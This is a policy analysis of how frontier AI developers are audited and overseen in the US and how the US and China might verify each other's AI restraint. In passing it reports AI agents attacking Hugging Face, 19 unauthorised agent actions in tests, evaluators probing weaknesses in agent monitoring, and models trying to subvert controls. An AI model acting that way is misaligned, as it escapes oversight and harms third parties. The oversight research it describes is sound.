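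CAISI's $15 million budget, divided among 59 models, would come to about $250,000 each. At the $240,000 a year that CBO assumed for each new Commerce employee under the Chip Security Act, the whole budget would pay for about 62 people and leave nothing for computers. The comparison with Britain is rough, because the British institute also tests American models, but CAISI is clearly small for the work that Congress might give it.

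Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to find that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before suspending it. Without enough staff and computing power to test the model, the secretary would have to rely on the developer's evidence or act on a suspicion that might not survive a court challenge. The power to suspend models could then go unused for years.

Private audits reduce the need for government staff. In Illinois, the largest developers will pay for their own audits and share the state's administrative costs. But the state still needs people who can recognise a poor audit, particularly because they will see a redacted version. The Act bars financial interests between a developer and its auditor and forbids payment that depends on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, though, and the auditor may want to be hired again next year.

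Lee and Hedlin suggest that an industry association or a government agency should choose and pay the auditors. An agency would be more independent, since the largest developers could dominate an association, but the agency would need enough expertise to choose auditors well. Giving the testing centre more money would help in either case.

### Large firms, open models and state power

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network argued that audits would be expensive for start-ups with few or no lawyers. If so, a safety law could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from future competitors, and it is understandable to suspect this given their support for SB 315.

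The $500 million revenue threshold answers most of this objection, because a small start-up does not have to buy an audit however large its model is. The companies that lobbied for the law will have to pay for audits, while their smaller competitors will not. Kudon replied that $500 million will become less impressive as AI companies grow. The Act does not adjust the figure automatically, but from 2029 the agency in charge can recommend changes in its annual reports. Even without a change, a company with that much revenue can probably afford an audit.

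Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, supports the Illinois law but fears that its modest standards could become permanent. A company that wanted to avoid strict regulation would have good reason to support audits that check whether it keeps its own promises, and then insist that every other government adopt the same model. A federal ceiling at this level would make the problem worse by preventing states from trying anything stronger.

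The definition of a frontier model creates a different problem for companies that build on open models, because it counts the computing used in the original training run as well as in any later changes. If a start-up takes an open model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and adapts it with another 10²³, the start-up has used only a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold, but the finished model is above it. Kudon said that companies like this would typically fall within the definition.

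The text is unclear about this because it also defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model using that much computing power, and a court might decide that the start-up had not. Even if Kudon is right, the start-up would need an audit only if its revenue exceeded $500 million, though it would still have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by counting only the computing power that a company used itself, but they would then need another rule for a large company that turned an open model into something much more dangerous.

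TechNet objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The amendments and California's new criteria partly address this objection. Illinois auditors have no power to block a model, and the attorney general has to go to court even to collect a fine for a missed audit. These limits make the law less threatening to companies but also less useful in an emergency.

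Federal proposals would give more power to fewer people. The Sanders-Casar bill would require companies to get the new department's approval before releasing an advanced model, so an official who is cautious or under political pressure could block a useful product indefinitely. Casar responds that other industries do not get to set their own level of risk. Medicines normally need approval before release, but medical regulators have established methods for running trials, and nobody yet has equally reliable tests for advanced AI.

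The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is narrower, but Democrats may also hesitate to give it to the current administration. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. Under both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft, he would decide which AI developers had done enough.

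## Why companies accept or refuse outside checks

Illinois will not require safety audits until 2028, so for now outsiders get access to American AI companies mainly by invitation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access, though no law required it. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, the day the essay appeared. By the end of the month, executives of six companies had signed a looser voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord.

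### What pushes companies to accept

Good researchers can choose where they work, which gives them some influence over companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he uses this influence on rivals. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. He doesn't name the companies, and the account makes his own look good. The employees' letter of July is firmer evidence of what staff wanted. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had also resigned from Anthropic before Amodei's essay appeared. But Amodei gave different reasons for his change of mind, namely that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that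 OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The evidence that customers push companies to accept outside checks comes mostly from the companies themselves. The Accord presents its controls as a way to build trust with customers and the public, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The signers evidently expect reassurance to be good for business, but this is weaker evidence than a customer refusing to buy without an audit. Insurers could press harder by charging more, and government buyers by going elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues forecast something like this, but The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a detailed account of the autumn's negotiations between developers and evaluators, doesn't mention insurers or government buyers.

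Investors give companies reasons both to accept outside checks and to resist them. Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus, the first formal step towards a stock-market listing, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A company about to sell shares wants to look well run, and Alberto reports that some readers took the September essay for marketing, though he takes Amodei at his word. But the company also has more to lose if an evaluator publishes something alarming or reveals a valuable method. A listing may therefore make a company more eager to announce checks than to let evaluators work freely.

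Liability similarly gives companies reasons both to accept and to refuse outside checks. A company in court can cite the checks as a sign of care, but its opponents can quote whatever the checkers found. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI named four outside assessors at around the same time, though the lawsuit cannot have prompted the whole programme, because OpenAI had promised evaluators two months earlier.

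Companies' wish to shape the law is easier to document. A company that already pays for a check gains when the law requires everyone else to do the same. The Decoder reported that Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models. In September he asked governments to make other developers match Anthropic's commitment. In November he proposed five principles for a federal law, including embedded evaluators, and presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a first move towards following them.

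Other companies may hope that voluntary checks will make a law unnecessary. The Western Journal describes the Accord as an attempt to avoid heavy regulation, but the Accord's text also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company could sign with either motive, so its signature is weak evidence of which one it had.

### What makes them hesitate

Fear of losing trade secrets is the best-documented reason companies resist outside checks. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express. The companies worried that evaluators would take what they learned to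 a competitor. One proposal would have company staff watch the evaluators at work, and another would bar anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Some of the conflict would remain even if both sides acted in good faith, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of a danger. If a new training method makes a model both cheaper and more deceptive, an evaluator would struggle to explain the danger without describing the method.

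Evaluators are another target for thieves. METR, the non-profit that Anthropic chose as its first closely embedded evaluator, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen its key to public AI models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Attackers would have more reason to target an evaluator with employee-level access to unreleased models.

Delay seems to have mattered less, probably because the checks on offer do little to slow development. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that companies have presented evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it. The checks do take some staff time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for one review. An evaluator who could hold up a release would be a far greater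 burden, particularly if competitors had no such evaluator.

A company can let in an evaluator without consulting anyone, but competition law may make it hard for rivals to agree to slow down together. Courts and regulators are generally suspicious of agreements between competitors to limit output. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. An accord signed at the White House may make companies less nervous about meeting to discuss safety standards, though it does not change the law.

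IFP wants any policy on automated AI research to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies. A voluntary check can easily put those companies at a disadvantage, because their rivals can stay out.

### Five developers and a threshold

In an example with invented numbers, five developers each decide whether to accept outside checks. A developer that accepts gains 5 through public trust and fewer accidents, but loses 2 for every rival that has not accepted. A developer that refuses gets 0.

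| Developers that accept | Gain for each | Loss for each | Net result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | +5 |

A developer that accepts outside checks alone loses 3 and has reason to withdraw. If two accept, each loses 1, so they withdraw too. If three accept, they come out ahead, and a fourth then gains 3 by joining and a fifth gains 5. Universal refusal and universal acceptance are therefore both stable, because no developer gains by changing its choice alone.

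A conditional pledge can move a group of five developers from none accepting checks to all accepting them. Each developer that signs promises to accept checks once at least two others have made the same promise. Signing first carries no risk because the promise has no effect until a third company signs, and three such promises are enough to bring in all five.

The result depends on whether other companies gain what adopters lose. So far the example has assumed they don't, as when the losses are staff time or paperwork. Suppose instead that customers switch to the companies without checks, so that each holdout gains the 2 that each adopter loses to it. When four developers have accepted checks, the fifth gets 5 by joining them but 8 by staying out, so it stays out. Three promises are therefore no longer enough. A pledge that takes effect only when all five have signed would still work, because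 a holdout would have no adopters to take customers from, but it gives every company a veto. A law that binds all five works whether or not holdouts would gain customers.

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in two OpenAI models, especially around misuse, while OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were weaker at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. Both companies accepted some bad publicity, but they gave away few secrets because anyone could already use the models, and both had released newer ones by the time the results came out.

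### From one essay to six signatures

In September 2026 Anthropic acted without waiting for others. By the numbers above, that was a mistake unless it expected others to follow or valued the checks at more than 8. The step may also have been less of a burden than it seemed, because METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and a METR staff member had spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents.

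Amodei argued for going further because evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic already published risk reports of several hundred pages, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). There is also a technical reason for going further. Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

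Altman's promise took the number of adopters to two, still short of the threshold in the example. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right" and made no commitment. On 29 September, the White House Accord brought in Google, Meta and xAI alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as the chipmaker Nvidia. All five large American developers had then accepted outside checks, at least on paper.

They had accepted something easier than Amodei's proposal, however. Each signer undertakes to set up four layers of control:

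1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work as intended
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The Accord does not name a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. As in Illinois, the auditor checks only whether a company's controls operate as intended, and controls can do so and still be too weak. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In the five-company example, each company either accepts checks or refuses them, but real companies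 can join the majority by choosing the least burdensome check that counts.

### What the evaluators got

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October, and OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them. thezvi reproduces more of the conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

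| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal systems; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Left to each company |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Approved employees; OpenAI must hear of substantive talks with others | Left to each company |
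| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Auditors report to a board committee |
| Who picks the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |

METR's position at Anthropic is exceptional. The company plans three tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to have no shares in the company and no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR can probably afford to work without a fee, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months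 to August, but a smaller evaluator might find it harder.

OpenAI's terms disappointed many researchers who had taken Altman's promise literally. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to speak to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI will give METR a narrower scope than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but its source for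 this claim about METR is OpenAI's own footnote.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said the programme supports its commitments under the Accord. Thezvi finds that plausible but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's stronger promise in September, which the announcement left out. I agree, although a four-month pilot could still grow into something closer to what Altman promised.

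METR has already published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. On 22 October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. But METR had done similar work before either company promised embedded access, so these reports are poor evidence of what that access adds. Apollo's four months will end around mid-March 2027 if it started at once.

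### Promises that companies narrowed or dropped

Before the autumn's promises, companies had broken or dropped others. Baker and colleagues cite broken safety commitments, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's revised policy is also a conditional pledge, but its condition discourages restraint. In the five-company example, each developer promises to act if enough rivals act too, so each promise makes the next one easier to make. Anthropic's policy lets the company stop only when it is comfortably ahead. If two close competitors adopted that policy, neither would ever pause, however worried both were.

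Testing by outsiders has lasted better than promises to pause. OpenAI has let independent groups evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023, and has since widened the range of groups. The obvious difference is that testing takes a company a little time and perhaps causes some embarrassment, whereas a pause could lose it customers and let competitors get ahead. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have a fair chance of staying, at least while the companies can tolerate their findings. Getting a company to keep a promise to slow down when those evaluators raise an alarm would take much more than an essay by a chief executive.

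### When the company picks the auditor

An honest, competent evaluator can still mislead the public if the company decided where to look. Suppose a developer's work falls into ten areas, and half of all developers have serious problems in exactly two of them. An evaluator examines five areas and finds nothing wrong. If the evaluator picked the areas at random, it had only a 22% chance of missing both problems if they existed, so the clean result lowers the chance that this developer has them from 50% to about 18%. If the developer knew where its problems were and steered the evaluator away from them, the chance is still 50%, even though the report could be word for word the same.

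Developers do not always know where their problems are. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. An evaluator who sees only what the company considers relevant will tend to miss the same problems the company does, which is why Von Arx wants evaluators to talk freely with employees.

A company that chooses its auditor can also influence the report without asking for changes. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders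 in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and redacting. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Having too little time and too few people can also distort a report. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory. He points out that the bank supervisors Anthropic compares its evaluators to work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice.

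Even so, an evaluator the company picked can be sharply critical. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risks from automated AI research were under control and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other things, it objected that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on had a small sample and loose questions. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. One case cannot show that criticism is safe for evaluators, especially those less well known than METR, but it is evidence against the view that these reviews are only for show.

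### Proposed remedies

The easiest remedy is to require evaluators to disclose the limits of their evaluations. Apollo calls its right to do this "meta-transparency". In the ten-area example, readers would learn who had chosen the five areas and could discount a clean report accordingly, but the evaluator would still have no access to the other five.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts from the developer's own safety claims. For example, the developer might claim that no model has tried to subvert its controls during internal use. The evaluator then tries to prove or disprove the claim and reports publicly. A definite claim makes it harder to quietly narrow the evaluation's scope, because everyone can see what evidence would test it. The developer could still avoid making an awkward claim.

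METR proposed in October that developers allow timely publication and private interviews with staff. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have asked in a signed letter for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. That protection matters most to evaluators who depend on repeat invitations.

None of these measures changes who picks the evaluator. Lee and Hedlin suggest that a public agency choose and pay the auditors, but few companies are likely to volunteer for an auditor they cannot replace. The signers of the Accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If these included rules on access and publication, the signers would be writing the rules for their own auditors.

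## Bringing the United States and China to accept mutual checks

If the United States and China want to rely on each other's restraint, they need checks that both governments accept. Neither government would be much reassured by an auditor that the other country's companies or ministries chose or controlled. By early December 2026 the two countries had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to any checks.

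### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a new dialogue between their governments. The Chinese government announced this as a formal result of the summit, but the US government issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

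US officials were more forthcoming in September. Before Xi's visit to the White House, they proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. After the summit, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. China, as quoted in War on the Rocks, said more generally that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

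The White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the AI relationship with China, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

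| Commitment | Who put it on record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments, in September | Confirmation that the exchange due by November took place |
| Channel for AI incidents | The White House, in September | A definition of an incident and a duty to report one |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent, in his 10 November speech | Access to the other side's models or results |
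| Closer coordination on AI safety | China, after the Shenzhen meeting | Specific measures |
| Human involvement in all military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in a television interview after Shenzhen | A written text and a way to monitor compliance |

None of these commitments includes verification. War on the Rocks treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation without limiting what either side can build.

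Exchanging test methods comes closest to verification. If both countries used the same test, each would understand the other's results but would still have to take them on trust. The military pledge would be much harder to check. VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments also still have to decide which operations it covers and how much human participation is enough. Requiring an officer to approve a machine's choice of target, for example, would give the officer little control if there were only five seconds to decide.

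As of 3 December, the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

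### How far each side will go

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the September agreement but warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good", though he also said "we have to watch it". Taken literally, these remarks rule out a world regulator but not a bargain between two countries. However, mutual checks would let Chinese officials examine American companies' property, and opponents could easily describe that as foreign control.

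In China, the firmest resistance is to slowing AI development. Gao Wen, who sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and the market should determine the pace of development.

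Gao and Gong only advise on policy, but Xi has made similar statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that in July he called for measures to "forestall loss of control", including technological monitoring and early warning. He did not call for slower AI development. Beijing might therefore prefer a rule against systems that rewrite their own goals to a limit on the size of training runs. Xi also wants a global framework, which Kratsios rejects, so a two-country agreement would at least postpone that dispute.

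Amodei argued in September that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. With a hypothetical lead of eight months, they could delay by at most eight months. A verified agreement to slow down together would remove that limit, because the American lead would still be eight months after both countries paused for a year.

China has good reason to refuse a deal that keeps it permanently behind the United States. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept such a deal, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. A deal could also let the gap shrink. If American companies paused for twelve months and Chinese ones for eight, the American lead would fall from eight months to four, and China would gain something by signing.

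The US government might not accept any reduction in its lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down how big it would have to be. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". An official who thinks that way will always have a reason to postpone an agreement, however much inspectors could verify.

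### A paper by authors from both countries

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by twelve authors from the United States, Europe and China. Shih and colleagues aim to support dialogue now, in case more capable AI systems later require more ambitious measures. They do not offer a draft treaty.

Recent cooperation between the United States and China on military risks has involved more discussion than verification. In 2024 the two countries agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections to confirm it. Washington and Moscow had decades of experience with arms control by the time they inspected each other's missile sites.

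The paper also examines how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. Suppose both governments want to prevent AI from helping anyone create a new pathogen. Inspectors cannot look for "help", so the governments would have to settle:

- which models the rule covers, such as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- which test the developer must run, and what score counts as a failure
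- when the developer must run it

The United States and China could check a claim such as "the developer ran this test before releasing this model, and the model scored below the limit". This is much easier than judging whether AI models are dangerous, but it covers less. A smaller model might be just as dangerous, and the test might miss a new method of making a pathogen.

The paper's three approaches (oversight, proof and infrastructure) suit different claims. The hypothetical claims in this table show why one approach would not be enough.

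| Claim | Approach | What the other side would need |
|---|---|---|
| Managers did not overrule a failed safety test | Oversight | Interviews with staff and access to internal records |
| The model on sale is the one that passed the test | Proof | A digital fingerprint of each model and a comparison that both sides trust |
| Nobody carried out a large undeclared training run at this site | Infrastructure | Chip counts, power readings and network data |

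Oversight would be particularly awkward between the United States and China. A Chinese engineer who talked openly to an American inspector might worry about an espionage charge, and an American engineer might worry about leaking trade secrets.

Shih and colleagues also discuss how to do research that both sides trust. Experts from each country could try to cheat the equipment using older chips and openly available models, so a successful attack would reveal no real secrets. Even then, an American engineer who shared a design with a Chinese colleague might need an export licence. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding acceptable arrangements will require more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

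Americans who distrust China are not the only people interested in better evidence. In August, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cited a British report of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in controlled tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that American laboratories need inspecting too.

### What unofficial talks can do

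Track 2 dialogues are talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. One of the longest-running on AI began in October 2019 between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to a CISS collection of essays, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. Each side had also published three reports on AI terminology.

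Nearly seven years of meetings produced shared terminology, and the incident channel needs the same kind of work. Gong wants the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report. Experts can work through disputed cases without committing their governments, such as whether a model that escapes from a test environment but harms nobody should count.

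Track 2 participants can also compare how each country regulates AI. Researchers from the Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars did this at Fudan University in March 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Participants may carry ideas from one project to another. Lu Chuanying, for instance, contributed to both the Safe AI Forum paper and the CISS collection.

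Unofficial talks may survive a political crisis better than official ones. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a former US diplomat recalls that China suspended official talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The diplomat also warns that governments may not use the channels they have. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, China declined the US defence secretary's request for a call. The Tsinghua–Brookings series of unofficial talks outlasted both disputes.

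Track 2 participants cannot open a data centre, require a company to report an accident or promise that an inspector will get a visa. They may not know what their governments most want to hide. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends using Track 2 for less sensitive matters and official talks for the rest. A scholar writing for CISS expects little mutual transparency in the near term about AI related to nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities. A joint paper can show officials what a workable check might look like, but they may still decide that the check would reveal too much.

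### Why Beijing distrusts chip tracking

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches.

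The regulator did not publish evidence of hidden controls in the H20, but American interest in such controls was real. Eleven weeks earlier, Bill Foster had introduced his bill to track exported chips, and he also wanted regulators to be able to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Chinese officials could therefore worry that Congress might one day require a back door, even if they had not found one.

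The main difficulty with building support for AI verification through export controls is that it makes the technology harder for China to accept. Members of Congress from both parties support the Chip Security Act largely because it would make it harder for China to get American chips. The same argument gives Beijing reason to think chip-based checks are meant to weaken China. If an American negotiator later proposed similar technology to verify an agreement, Chinese officials would already know it as a way to enforce restrictions on their country.

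Bessent has to defend both chip controls and dialogue with China. He told the House Financial Services Committee that keeping advanced chips from other countries was "very important" and accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. IFP's plan also combines the two policies by recommending closing gaps in chip controls and using the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

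By widening the American lead, export controls could make Washington more willing to slow down, and a promise to relax some of them could give China a reason to accept inspections. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and the United States cannot track how those chips are used. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, which he linked to China's efforts to develop its own chips. The more those efforts succeed, the less an agreement could rely on features in American hardware.

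The two governments could reduce suspicion by keeping verification separate from export enforcement. Monitoring devices could sit outside the chips and use designs that both sides had examined, as Harack and colleagues propose. The devices could report on the chips without being able to switch them off. The companies that own American data centres would have to accept the same devices, and they would probably object.

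The information China declared would be the hardest part to keep separate from export control enforcement. If China declared a large training run honestly, it might have to reveal that some of the chips were smuggled or that a Chinese company had rented them abroad. American officials would then want to close those routes, so China might declare its runs only if the United States promised not to use the declarations to enforce export controls. Members of Congress who had voted for chip tracking to catch smugglers would find that promise very hard to accept.

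### A sequence from warnings to inspections

The two governments could begin with checks that reveal little and add more demanding ones as they gain experience. The table shows one possible sequence. The Chinese entries are inferences from each body's responsibilities, because outsiders see little of how these bodies settle disagreements.

| Step | What it would newly expose | Who could block it in the United States | Who could block it in China |
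|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Security failures and the abilities of unreleased models | AI companies; Congress, by not requiring reports | The Cyberspace Administration; security services |
| Shared test methods | Which dangers each side can and cannot detect | Security agencies; members of Congress who fear helping China | Ministries that share responsibility for AI; security services |
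| Declared training runs | The size, timing and location of major projects | Frontier developers; the Commerce Department; Congress | Economic planners; the armed forces |
| Inspections | The layout of data centres and possibly secret work inside them | Data-centre owners; intelligence agencies; the Senate, if the agreement is a treaty | The armed forces; security services; the top leadership |

#### Incident notices

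Neither government can report an incident it doesn't know about. US companies have no federal duty to report incidents, and the White House Accord does not create one, as Lee and Hedlin note in Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. A White House task force is working on reporting mechanisms but has no regulatory powers. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff.

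The Hugging Face breach shows how little warning a notice might give. OpenAI told the public a day after tracing the attack to its agents, so even an immediate warning from Washington would have reached Beijing at most a day before everyone else knew. An incident that crosses the border is easier to confirm because the victim has its own records, but the other country would have nothing to compare with a notice about an accident inside a laboratory.

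IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a phased arrangement with a coordinating group and specialist subgroups, modelled partly on an existing forum where the two militaries discuss safety at sea. After an incident, the two sides would consult each other and review what happened. That review could be the first modest form of verification, since each side could question the other's explanation and ask for supporting records.

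#### Shared test methods

Carnegie suggests sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade control. American researchers have more experience with such tests, so the United States would probably give more than it received at first. Some members of Congress might object, but the United States would also benefit if Chinese developers caught a dangerous model before releasing it.

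The governments could compare how they choose questions, grade answers and decide what counts as a failure without sharing everything. They could withhold a list of questions about making a pathogen, for example, because the list itself could be dangerous. They could then run the same harmless test on an openly available model and compare results. This would check the method without giving either side access to a secret model.

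Both countries would need more testing capacity. IFP wants the US testing centre to get at least $84 million a year, more than five times its current budget. In China, many leading experts work in private research institutes that cannot require companies to open their models. A Chinese official might therefore agree to a test without having the right staff to run it.

#### Declared training runs

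Each government would declare training runs above an agreed size to the other before the runs began, as in Daley's proposal, and would look for runs the other had not declared. The promise not to use declarations for export enforcement would become necessary at this step.

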